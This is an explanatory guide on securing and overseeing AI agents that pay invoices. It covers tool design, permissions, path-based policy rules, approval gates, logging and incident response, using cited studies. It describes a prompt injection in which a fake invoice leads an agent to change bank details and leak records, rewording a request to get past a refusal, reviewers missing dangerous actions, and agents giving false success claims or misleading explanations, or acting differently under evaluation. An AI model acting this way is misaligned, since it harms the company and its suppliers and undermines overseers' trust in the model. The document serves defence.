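The design of each tool matters as much as the list of tools an agent may use. If a payment tool takes a bank account and an amount from the model, the model can send any sum to anyone. A safer tool takes only an invoice number. Ordinary software then checks the order and delivery, and fills in the amount and bank account from the company's records. The model can still pick the wrong invoice, but it can't invent a bank account.

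One broad entry can make the whole list ineffective. The problem is usually a tool that runs code, because a script can contact other systems directly. An agent that pays invoices doesn't need such a tool. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered every command or a very broad group of them, such as any command that starts Python.

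### Narrow and short-lived access

The next limit is the agent's account, `ap-agent`, whose permissions the accounting system checks on every request from a tool. If IT has not given the account permission to edit bank details, release payments or open payroll, the system refuses those requests, even when a tool is faulty or a fraudster has taken control of the model.

With just-in-time access, the agent's account has its permissions only during a run. For example, at the start of each run, a separate service could issue a token that expires after five minutes and covers one payment, up to the value of one order. Someone who stole the token could do little more than pay a real supplier for a real delivery.

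The six agencies add that an agent should never change its own privileges. If it passes work to another agent, the permission it passes on should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it. The agencies also suggest using separate agents for reading and acting.

### Rules on the order of actions

Fixed permissions can't express every rule a company needs. Suppose a company pays some contractors through payroll. Its accounts-payable agent has to check payroll to avoid paying their invoices twice, and it also has to email suppliers. Both permissions are reasonable, but an email the agent writes after reading payroll could contain somebody's salary. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, tests for this kind of harm.

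Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that judge an action by what came before it. Lightly simplified, each rule is a function:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- *A* is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose, owner and risk level.
- *P* is the path so far, meaning the steps the agent has completed in this run, with their inputs and outputs.
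- *s* is the action the agent proposes to take next.
- Σ is the state of the organisation. It holds facts that one agent's path doesn't contain, such as which other agents have opened payroll.

The value of π is the probability that the action would break the rule. The same inputs must always give the same value, so that an auditor can check a decision later. For payroll, two values are enough: π is 1 if *s* sends an email outside the company and *P* includes a payroll read, and 0 otherwise.

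Here are two runs with the same three steps:

| Step | Email before payroll | π | Payroll before email | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the pump supplier's invoice | 0 | Open the pump supplier's invoice | 0 |
| 2 | Email the supplier a payment date | 0 | Read payroll | 0 |
| 3 | Read payroll | 0 | Email the supplier a payment date | 1 |

In the first run, the email can't leak payroll data because the agent hasn't read any yet. In the second, the policy engine (the program that applies the rules) blocks the email. The engine can keep a single yes-or-no entry for whether the agent has read payroll data, so it doesn't have to search the whole history at each step.

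The rule doesn't depend on the email's content, which makes it hard to evade. It stops a salary even when it is disguised as an invoice reference, but it also stops a harmless note about Thursday's payment. The company could have ordinary software send those notes from a template, or have the rule return 0 once a person has approved the exact email.

Memory is harder to handle. If the agent saves a salary to its notes on Monday and starts a new run on Tuesday, Tuesday's path contains no payroll read, so the engine has to record in Σ that the notes hold payroll data. It needs a similar record when one agent passes data to another.

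If several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)… to get the probability that the action breaks at least one. Two rules that each return 0.3 give 0.51. The formula assumes that the risks are independent, so two rules that react to the same fact count it twice. In the system the paper describes, the inputs are also severity ratings that nobody has calibrated against real violations, so they aren't true probabilities yet. A company can avoid both problems by using only rules that return 0 or 1 and blocking an action if any rule returns 1.

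### What prompts, permissions and path rules can guarantee

| | Instructions in the prompt | Fixed access control | Path rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the decision depends on | All the text the model reads | The agent and the type of action | Also the action's details, earlier steps and the organisation's state |
| Payroll, then email | The model probably won't send the email | The agent can do both, or can never do one of them | The engine blocks the email only after a payroll read |
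| Guarantee | None | The agent can't take a forbidden type of action | The agent can't complete a forbidden sequence |
| Main weakness | The model may ignore or misread them | It can't distinguish good uses of a permission from bad ones | It misses unrecorded steps and sequences nobody thought of |

In the notation above, fixed access control is a rule that uses only *A* and the type of *s*. A prompt changes which actions the model is likely to propose but doesn't check any of them, so it isn't a rule of this kind.

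The guarantees in the last two columns hold only if the agent can't get around the check. A script that the model writes and runs counts as a single step, so the engine can miss a payroll read and an email inside the script. If the engine itself fails, Kaptein and colleagues recommend that agents stop, which for the accounts-payable agent means late payments.

Path rules aren't always necessary. The company could replace the payroll permission with a tool that returns only yes or no when asked whether payroll has already paid an invoice. The agent would never see a salary, so it could email suppliers before or after checking. That seems a better solution here because it needs no policy engine. Path rules are more useful when an agent has to read sensitive text in full, as a contracts assistant would.

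Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and all three list an affiliation with Kyvvu, the company developing the policy engine they describe. The logic of the payroll rule doesn't depend on an experiment, but a company can't learn from the paper how many violations such rules would stop or how much useful work they would block.

### Policy written as code

A company can write its rules in files that software applies, an approach known as policy as code. IT can then review, test and reverse changes to the rules, as with any other software. Kaptein and colleagues recommend starting a new rule in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. If the payroll rule would have stopped 30 harmless emails in a week, IT can fix it before it starts blocking emails to suppliers.

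Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, tested a system of this kind on CUGA, IBM's open-source agent. Its policies can refuse a request at the start, give the model a step-by-step guide, add warnings to tool descriptions, pause for approval, or format the final answer. The researchers ran two sets of office tasks on three models, with and without policies, and measured how many tasks the agent completed correctly:

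| Model | 27 insurance tasks | 26 back-office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75% → 100% | 49.2% → 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% → 96% | 28.5% → 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% → 96% | 50.0% → 68.5% |

The researchers also varied the number of policies on the back-office tasks, using GPT-OSS-120B. Averaged over three runs, the success rate was 46.2% with no policies, 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five.

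These large gains were in completed tasks, not prevented violations. According to the paper's appendix, four of the five policies were guides for the model and the fifth was a set of warnings about unreliable tools. All five work by changing what the model reads, so none is an enforced limit. They also address errors the agent made on these same 26 tasks, such as giving a total when the user wanted an average, so the gain on new tasks would probably be smaller. Across the main tests, policies increased the amount of text the models processed by 45% to 226%.

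The paper only demonstrates the enforced policies. In the demonstration, a user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database, and the system refuses. An attacker then gets past the refusal by rewording the request, but the system pauses for approval when the agent tries to delete a database. The approval policy works here because it checks which tool the agent is about to call, however the request is worded.

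### Spending and volume limits

Suppose the agent normally queues 40 payments a day, averaging $2,000 each, for a total of $80,000. The company could set the payment system to hold any payment above $10,000 and to stop the agent after 60 payments or $120,000 in a day. The $10,000 limit would have held the $600,000 payment to the fraudster. The daily limits would keep an agent stuck in a loop from queuing payments all night.

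The payment system has to add up an agent's payments across runs, because a faulty trigger can start a new run every minute. It should also add up payments to each supplier and limit the total to the value of that supplier's open orders. A fraudster who knows about the $10,000 limit can get around it by sending several invoices for $9,900, but a limit on the total is harder to get around.

A daily limit only caps each day's loss, so a fault that goes unnoticed for three days could cost the company up to $360,000 under the $120,000 limit. To prevent duplicate payments, the payment system needs a separate check that refuses a second payment with the same supplier and invoice number. The agent can then safely retry a payment after a timeout.

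An agent should also be stopped when its actions are blocked repeatedly. An invoice agent that requests payroll data three times in one morning, for example, is probably broken or under attack. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that halts the agent after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

### Approval gates

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposal for evaluating agents, gives the example of a finance agent making a $75,000 payment under a policy that requires approval above $50,000. The agent fills in the payment, and the system holds it and records who asked, which rule applied and why it stopped the payment. After the approver signs off, the system checks the same request again and releases the payment. *CAGE-1* gives the agent better scores with this approval gate than without it, but the scores are illustrative and Sure reports no test of a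 real agent.

#### How carefully people check

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests; it had earlier reported 93%. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they will object when they have something meaningful to judge.

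Anthropic also directly tested whether people pay attention to permission requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

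Anthropic's automated reviewer, a separate model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed only six that a tester caught, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic was promoting the automated reviewer, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, but these facts would not easily explain the fall in attention over a session.

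*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the incident in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking permission. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

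Finance staff may be more like the 113 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), who did not work in software. In the experiment, each participant supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. People who first set their own rules (allow, ask or never) for four kinds of action blocked about 40%.

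The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The comparison between groups is imperfect because Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. Also, no real money was at stake. Still, the result is a useful warning to companies that an "ask" rule only postpones the decision. A company that never wants an agent to change bank details should set that rule to "never".

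Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers when they approved each action. They saw only 18 requests, written in plain language. The dangerous actions also differed between the studies, so the comparison doesn't show how much the small number and plain wording of the requests helped.

#### What the approver needs to see

"Approve payment 8841?" gives the approver nothing to judge. A useful request might look like this:

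> **A $4,800 payment to the pump supplier is scheduled for Thursday.** It is for 40 pumps at $120 each, delivered Monday. The supplier's bank account changed yesterday, and nobody has phoned the supplier to confirm. You can cancel the payment until 2 p.m. on Thursday.

The payment system should fill in the summary from the company's records. If the agent writes the summary, a hidden instruction in an invoice could make the agent write a reassuring one. Anthropic takes a similar precaution with its automated reviewer, which reads the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations.

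A request for approval has to include any earlier step that affects the decision, such as a change of bank account. Approval should apply to one exact action and lapse if the amount or account changes. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a choice between approving an action once and approving that type of action for the whole session. Approval for the whole session may suit routine file edits, but not payments. If nobody answers a request to approve a payment, the payment should stay in the queue.

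Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the user can undo an action. They also suggest separating a refusal of one payment, which lets the agent continue with the next invoice, from a refusal to pay the supplier at all, which should stop the agent from trying again another way.

#### Keeping approval for a few actions

An agent can ask people for approval less often if the company first limits what it can do without asking. Coding agents are limited by a sandbox, a restricted area in which they can work freely. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the operating system enforces the sandbox for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that Codex has no network access by default.

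*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. A separate model reviewed the other 720, which would otherwise have gone to people for approval, and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask a person about the other three.

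Automated reviewers make mistakes too. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped, and OpenAI says it doesn't guarantee security. An early version of Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases. In those misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic says it shouldn't replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. For payments, a reviewing model is best used as an extra check that can block an action but can't approve one that needs a person's approval.

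The accounts-payable agent needs a person's approval for a first payment to a new or changed bank account, a payment above $10,000, or an invoice that doesn't match its order. If three of the day's 40 invoices meet one of these conditions and each takes three minutes to check, including a phone call where the bank account is new, the checks take nine minutes. Confirming all 120 of the agent's changes would take an hour.

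Sending approvers fewer requests doesn't guarantee that they'll pay attention, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Approvers should therefore have to do something that requires reading the request, such as entering the name of the person who confirmed the bank details by phone. The company can also test approvers as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a fake request that can't lead to a payment. If approvers let half of the fakes through, the approval step isn't working.

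### A test environment

Before the agent touches real records, it should run on a copy of the system with invented suppliers and a payment system that moves no money. The copy needs its own logins. If it shares a database or a key with the live system, a test can destroy real data, as the Replit and PocketOS incidents showed.

The next step is to run the agent on last month's invoices without letting it change anything, and compare its proposed payments with those that staff made. If it gets all 800 right, a common statistical rule says the true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 800, or about 0.4%, at 95% confidence, which would mean three wrong payments a month. A test with no errors therefore supports letting the agent queue small payments, but not removing the other limits.

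The test should also include invoices with hidden instructions, duplicate bills and suppliers with similar names, because an ordinary month may contain none of these. IT should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. The six agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, which is another reason to keep checking after launch.

### Actions the company can undo

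A company can often redesign an action so that it can take it back:

- **Payments** wait in the queue for at least one working day. Without that minimum, a payment that the agent queues at 6:40 on Thursday morning might leave a few hours later.
- **Emails** stay in the outbox until 9:30, when someone is there to stop them.
- **Changes to records** keep the old value, in a log that `ap-agent` can't edit.
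- **Deletions** only hide a record until a person confirms them.

Delaying payments helps only if someone checks a short daily list of unusual ones before they go out. A one-day hold won't stop an error that the company usually discovers two weeks later, when a supplier complains.

Undoing an action also doesn't undo what other people did because of it. If the agent wrongly tells a supplier that a payment is on its way, the supplier may ship the next order on credit before a correction arrives an hour later.

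### The accounts-payable agent with these limits

The analyst's original agent could make any of the errors in this table. The limits above add safeguards outside the model against most of them, but each can still happen in another form.

| Failure | Limit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text asks for new bank details | `ap-agent` can't edit bank details | The same email persuades a colleague to change them |
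| The agent retries after a timeout | The payment system refuses a duplicate invoice number | The supplier sends the same bill under a new number |
| The agent emails records to a stranger | Software sends a fixed message to the address on file | The address on file is out of date |
| The agent accepts new contract terms | The fixed message contains only a payment date | Nobody answers the supplier's proposal |
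| A fraudster diverts $600,000 | The payment waits for approval | The approver doesn't phone the supplier |
| The agent confuses two suppliers | Each payment needs a matching order and delivery | Both suppliers are owed the same amount |

The last failure, in which the agent pays the wrong one of two suppliers who are each owed $4,800, is the hardest to prevent because every tool, permission and limit has worked as intended. The agent handles 10,000 invoices a year (40 a day for 250 working days), so if it makes this mistake once in 2,000 invoices, the company will make five wrong payments a year. It can probably recover most of that money because it knows the suppliers who received it and pays them regularly.

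The limits also apply only to the agent they are set for. If the analyst gets tired of waiting for approvals and runs a private script under their own login, the permissions of `ap-agent` don't restrict that script. The payment system should apply the same limits to people, so that nobody can both change a supplier's bank details and release a payment to the new account.

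## Logs, shutdown and response after an incident

Some harmful actions will get past every limit. The company then has to stop the agent, work out what it did and tell the people affected, sometimes within three days. It can do little of this unless it was already keeping records before the incident.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent, as the analyst first built it, opens a fake invoice containing hidden instructions at 6:40 on a Tuesday morning. It replaces the pump supplier's bank details with a fraudster's and emails the supplier records to an outside address. Those records include the names and bank accounts of 300 sole traders. At 9:20 a colleague notices the email in the sent folder.

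### What a log must hold

A basic log might show that the agent successfully edited a supplier record at 6:41 but omit the old account number and what the agent had read beforehand. *Auditable Agents* (2026) measures whether important actions appear in a log at all (action coverage) and whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action (record fidelity). A log that lists every call but omits the inputs and results has good coverage and poor fidelity.

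A useful record of the Tuesday change would contain the following:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Email received at 6:40, with the sender's full address; no user present |
| Login and permissions | The analyst's login, with everything it could open or change at the time |
| Model and settings | Model requested, model the vendor reported, version of the instructions and tool list |
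| Material read | Full text of the email and attachment, as the model received it |
| Tool call | Edit supplier record: supplier number, old account, new account |
| Approval | None required, under which version of the rules |
| Result | The accounting system accepted the change at 6:41 |

The log should include the text as the model received it because a person who opens the invoice won't see the hidden instructions. It should also include both the model name requested and the one reported, because a vendor may change the model behind a name. The auditing system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both. A sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) links each tool call to the session, the agent's plan and the permission it used. An investigator could then list everything the agent did with one permission after its plan changed.

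Saving the model's full input for every call takes a lot of space, because each call repeats the earlier text. If an agent takes 12 steps and each adds 5 kilobytes, the full copies come to 390 kilobytes, compared with 60 if the log stores each piece once and notes which calls included it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that repetitive logs also make it harder to find the entries that matter.

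*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent's developer build the logging and that the deployer configure and protect it. Here the developer is a finance analyst, who probably won't build any, so the company should choose platforms that log by default. The six agencies advise running agents where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it. The accounting system should also keep its own record. If that record shows an edit missing from the agent's log, someone may have tampered with the log.

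### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

If the colleague asks the agent why it changed the bank details, it may reply that the supplier requested the change. That sounds reasonable, so the colleague might stop investigating.

Like the PocketOS agent's "confession", such an answer is just more generated text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model has no access to the process that produced its output, and may give a coherent but misleading reason because the user seems to want one. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) asked three models to explain 20 cases each in which another system had done something demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 cases, and Gemini did in 19. The models are older, the samples are small, and the models were explaining another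 system's actions. But an agent questioned in a new session is in a similar position, because it knows about the earlier run only from the records it can read.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, a model's explanation of its own choice helps predict what it will do in similar cases, but about 7% of the explanations from leading models misled every predictor in the study. In one test scenario, GPT-5.2 let four men die and explained that it avoided active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it acted. Investigators can use an agent's explanation as a lead to check against the log.

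The agent's final message needs the same check. *MCAIR* (2026) treats a false claim of success as a mismatch with the recorded steps, not as evidence that the agent meant to deceive.

### Why repeating the prompt may not reproduce the action

Giving the agent the same invoice again may not help IT find the cause, because models generate text partly at random. The six agencies note that identical prompts can lead to different actions. The supplier's record has also changed since 6:40. *NovaFabric* (2026) adds that vendors change models, and the routing of requests between them, without notice, so Tuesday's model may no longer be available.

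A few clean runs don't show that the invoice was harmless. If the hidden text works once in 50 runs on average, 20 repeats have a 67% chance of producing no harmful action (0.98²⁰), and IT would need about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Repeated runs are better for comparing causes. IT can run the invoice in a test environment many times each with and without the hidden text, giving the agent the recorded tool results every time. The log is still the evidence of what happened on Tuesday.

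### Tracing responsibility

A log can connect an action to a login, but someone still has to work out who was responsible. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with 10 AI governance practitioners and other experts at companies expanding their use of agents, and on a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. Practitioners said deployers are expected to answer for their agents but struggle to oversee every one. They feared agents that keep setting themselves tasks with no clear owner to switch them off. In the survey, 76.1% rated audit trails critical or highly critical, and 80.2% said the same of safeguards that automatically block agents.

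The interviewees often valued decision traces more than logs of inputs and outputs. A trace includes the tool calls and the text a model writes while it works, such as "The supplier has new bank details, so I'll update the record." This text is better evidence than a later explanation because the model wrote it before acting, but it can still leave out the real cause.

The study is good evidence of what governance staff worry about. It doesn't test whether traces help identify the responsible person, and it doesn't explain how the survey's respondents were chosen. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software.

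When an agent uses an analyst's login, every log entry carries the analyst's name, but IT may have granted the permission to edit bank details and a manager may have agreed to let the agent run unattended. The company should record those decisions too, or the analyst may get all the blame.

### The first 72 hours

At 9:25 on Tuesday, the colleague calls the number in the AI policy. Whoever answers finds the agent in the register and switches it off on the platform. Messaging the agent to stop would be less reliable, because the model might not follow the instruction. Switching the agent off doesn't cancel what it has already queued, so the same person also holds the outbox and all supplier payments. If any money has gone to the new account, the company phones its bank immediately.

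**By 10:00, IT revokes the agent's access.** The agent used the analyst's login, so IT ends the analyst's sessions, changes the password and cancels the agent's connections to the mailbox and accounts. This locks the analyst out for part of the morning. IT disables the agent but doesn't delete it, because deletion might erase its history.

**By noon, IT preserves the records.** It copies the original email and attachment, the agent's instructions and memory, and the platform, mail and accounting logs. It also turns off automatic deletion. It records a hash for each file, a short code calculated from the contents, so the company can later show that nobody has altered the copy.

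Some records may already be gone. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined the assistant OpenClaw, which can start other agents to help it. By default, its records of these helpers become due for removal after 60 minutes, and another setting can delete them as soon as the helper finishes. A record from 6:41 could be gone before anyone reached the office, so the company needs to copy these records elsewhere automatically.

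**On Tuesday afternoon, IT should check what relied on the agent.** Suppose another agent copies supplier bank details into the refund system every morning at seven. It could send the fraudster a refund even after IT corrects the original record. IT should therefore list every agent and system that has read the supplier records since 6:41, and pause those that can move money. For this purpose, Elsayed and Jones's interviewees wanted dependency graphs, which map the tools and other agents that each agent connects to. IT should also check the agents' saved notes, because a hidden instruction copied into an agent's memory could take effect in a later run.

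On Wednesday, IT restores the old bank details from the log, and a colleague confirms them by calling the supplier on a known number. Restoring the whole database from Monday's backup would be simpler, but it would erase a day of other people's work. Nobody can take back the leaked records. IT also checks the agent's earlier runs, because Tuesday's invoice may not have been the first to cause harm.

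The company should tell its bank and insurer on Tuesday, because it can lose insurance cover if it gives notice late. It has until 9:20 on Friday morning to tell the data protection regulator. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends showing affected people only the action that involved them, the claimed reason for it, who is responsible and what remedy they have. Each sole trader would learn that their own bank details had leaked and whom to call, without seeing anyone else's details.

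The six agencies recommend testing these procedures in advance. The company could simulate an incident at 6:45 one morning and time how long the agent keeps running.

### Notification deadlines

| Rule | Whom it covers | First deadline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Tell affected people without undue delay if the risk is high |
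| NIS2, the EU's network security directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident | Fuller report within 72 hours, final report a month after that |
| US securities rules | Companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Disclose within four business days of deciding that the incident is material | Update when missing information becomes available |

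Under European regulators' guidance, the GDPR reporting period starts once a company is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. The sent email leaves little doubt, so the period starts at about 9:20 on Tuesday. It can also start when a vendor tells the company about a breach, so vendors need a contact address that a person reads. A company that doesn't have all the facts by the deadline can report what it knows and add the rest later.

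The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach may change. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring a report only if the risk to people is high. The security firm thinks the higher threshold could matter more than the extra day. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and also want 96 hours, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position. The 72-hour deadline applies until a new law takes effect. The proposal does not change the NIS2 deadlines.

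In the United States, Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that a company must describe a material incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The company has four business days to do this after deciding that the incident is material, and it can't unreasonably delay that decision. Updates are also due within four business days, according to Greenberg Traurig. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so one diverted $4,800 payment wouldn't qualify at a large company. An accident with no attacker can qualify. In April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to repeal or narrow the rule (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*).

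American states have their own breach laws. Since January 2026, California has generally required businesses to notify affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach.

### When an agent sees too much inside the company

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The data doesn't have to leave the company. It is probably a breach if the agent shows an intern a colleague's salary or overwrites a sole trader's bank details.

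Whether the company must report a data breach depends on the risk. It might not have to if one intern sees one salary and tells IT the same day, but it probably would if a list of everyone's sick leave were shared with a whole department. The company must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

If the agent could open payroll but never did, the company has a security weakness to fix but no breach. It's less clear whether there was a breach if the agent read payroll but no person saw the result. The company may have disclosed the data to an outsider if it has no data processing contract with the model's vendor. The salaries may also be in the agent's log, where IT staff can read them.

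American law is often more lenient about mistakes by staff. California's breach law exempts an employee who obtains data in good faith for the employer's purposes and doesn't misuse it. The rules for health data are stricter. One of Elsayed and Jones's interviewees, who works in healthcare, described how staff without access to patient records could get them through a colleague's agent. Federal health privacy rules treat such access as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that it compromised the data, though they exempt some good-faith mistakes.

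### Records as evidence for and against the company

In a negligence case, the company's records can show that it tested the agent, limited its access and stopped it within minutes. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* advises companies to document their risk controls, because jurors may treat unexpected AI behaviour as a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

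Records can also hurt a company. *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm Cravath, describes a hypothetical company that rushes out an internal agent because its competitors have one. The company connects the agent to live databases, having "considered and rejected" proposed limits on what data it takes in and which databases it can reach. A week later, an intern claims to be a board member and asks the agent about acquisition targets, and it answers from the minutes of earlier board meetings.

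The lawyers use the scenario to argue for better access controls. In court, a record of the decision to reject the limits would also help prove that the company knew about the risk, as an unenforced policy would.

The company still has good reason to record the decision. Emails and witnesses may reveal it anyway, and the company would then have no record of its reasons. Suppose the minutes read, "Rejected the full approval gate at $15,000 a year. A $5,000 gate prevents most of the harm. Review in six months." That entry supports an argument that the company took reasonable care. An entry that read "Rejected, would delay launch" would support an argument that it didn't.

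The company also shouldn't put off repairs for fear of appearing to admit fault, because American federal courts generally don't allow claimants to use later safety improvements as proof of negligence. Once the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence. If it deliberately destroys electronic records, a court can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company.

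#### Legal privilege

Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice. American courts also protect many documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protection covers the underlying facts, so sending the agent's log to a lawyer doesn't make it secret.

After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, a law firm directed the security company Mandiant to write a report. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and the court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators.

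A company can reduce this risk by having IT write a factual report for repairing the system, and having lawyers commission a separate analysis of liability and limit who sees it. IT's report should be accurate and avoid guesses about blame, since the other side may read it. The rules on keeping legal advice confidential vary by country, and advice from a company's own lawyers gets less protection in some European proceedings than advice from an outside firm.

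#### How long to keep logs

Keeping a complete log is itself a risk. Tuesday's log would contain a second copy of the 300 bank account details, possibly somewhere more people can open it. It would also show what colleagues asked the agent and when, so the rules on monitoring staff apply. Under the GDPR, the company can't keep personal data longer than it needs to, and people can ask for copies of the data it holds about them.

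*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends keeping a record that is secure enough for an audit but contains as little personal data as possible. Access and retention should depend on what each role needs. The company could keep the full text of each run for six months and a shorter record of each action for four years, the usual American time limit for suing over a sale of goods. The shorter record would show that `ap-agent` queued $4,800 for the pump supplier, and who approved it. If a supplier complained after a year, the company could prove what the agent did but might not be able to find out why.
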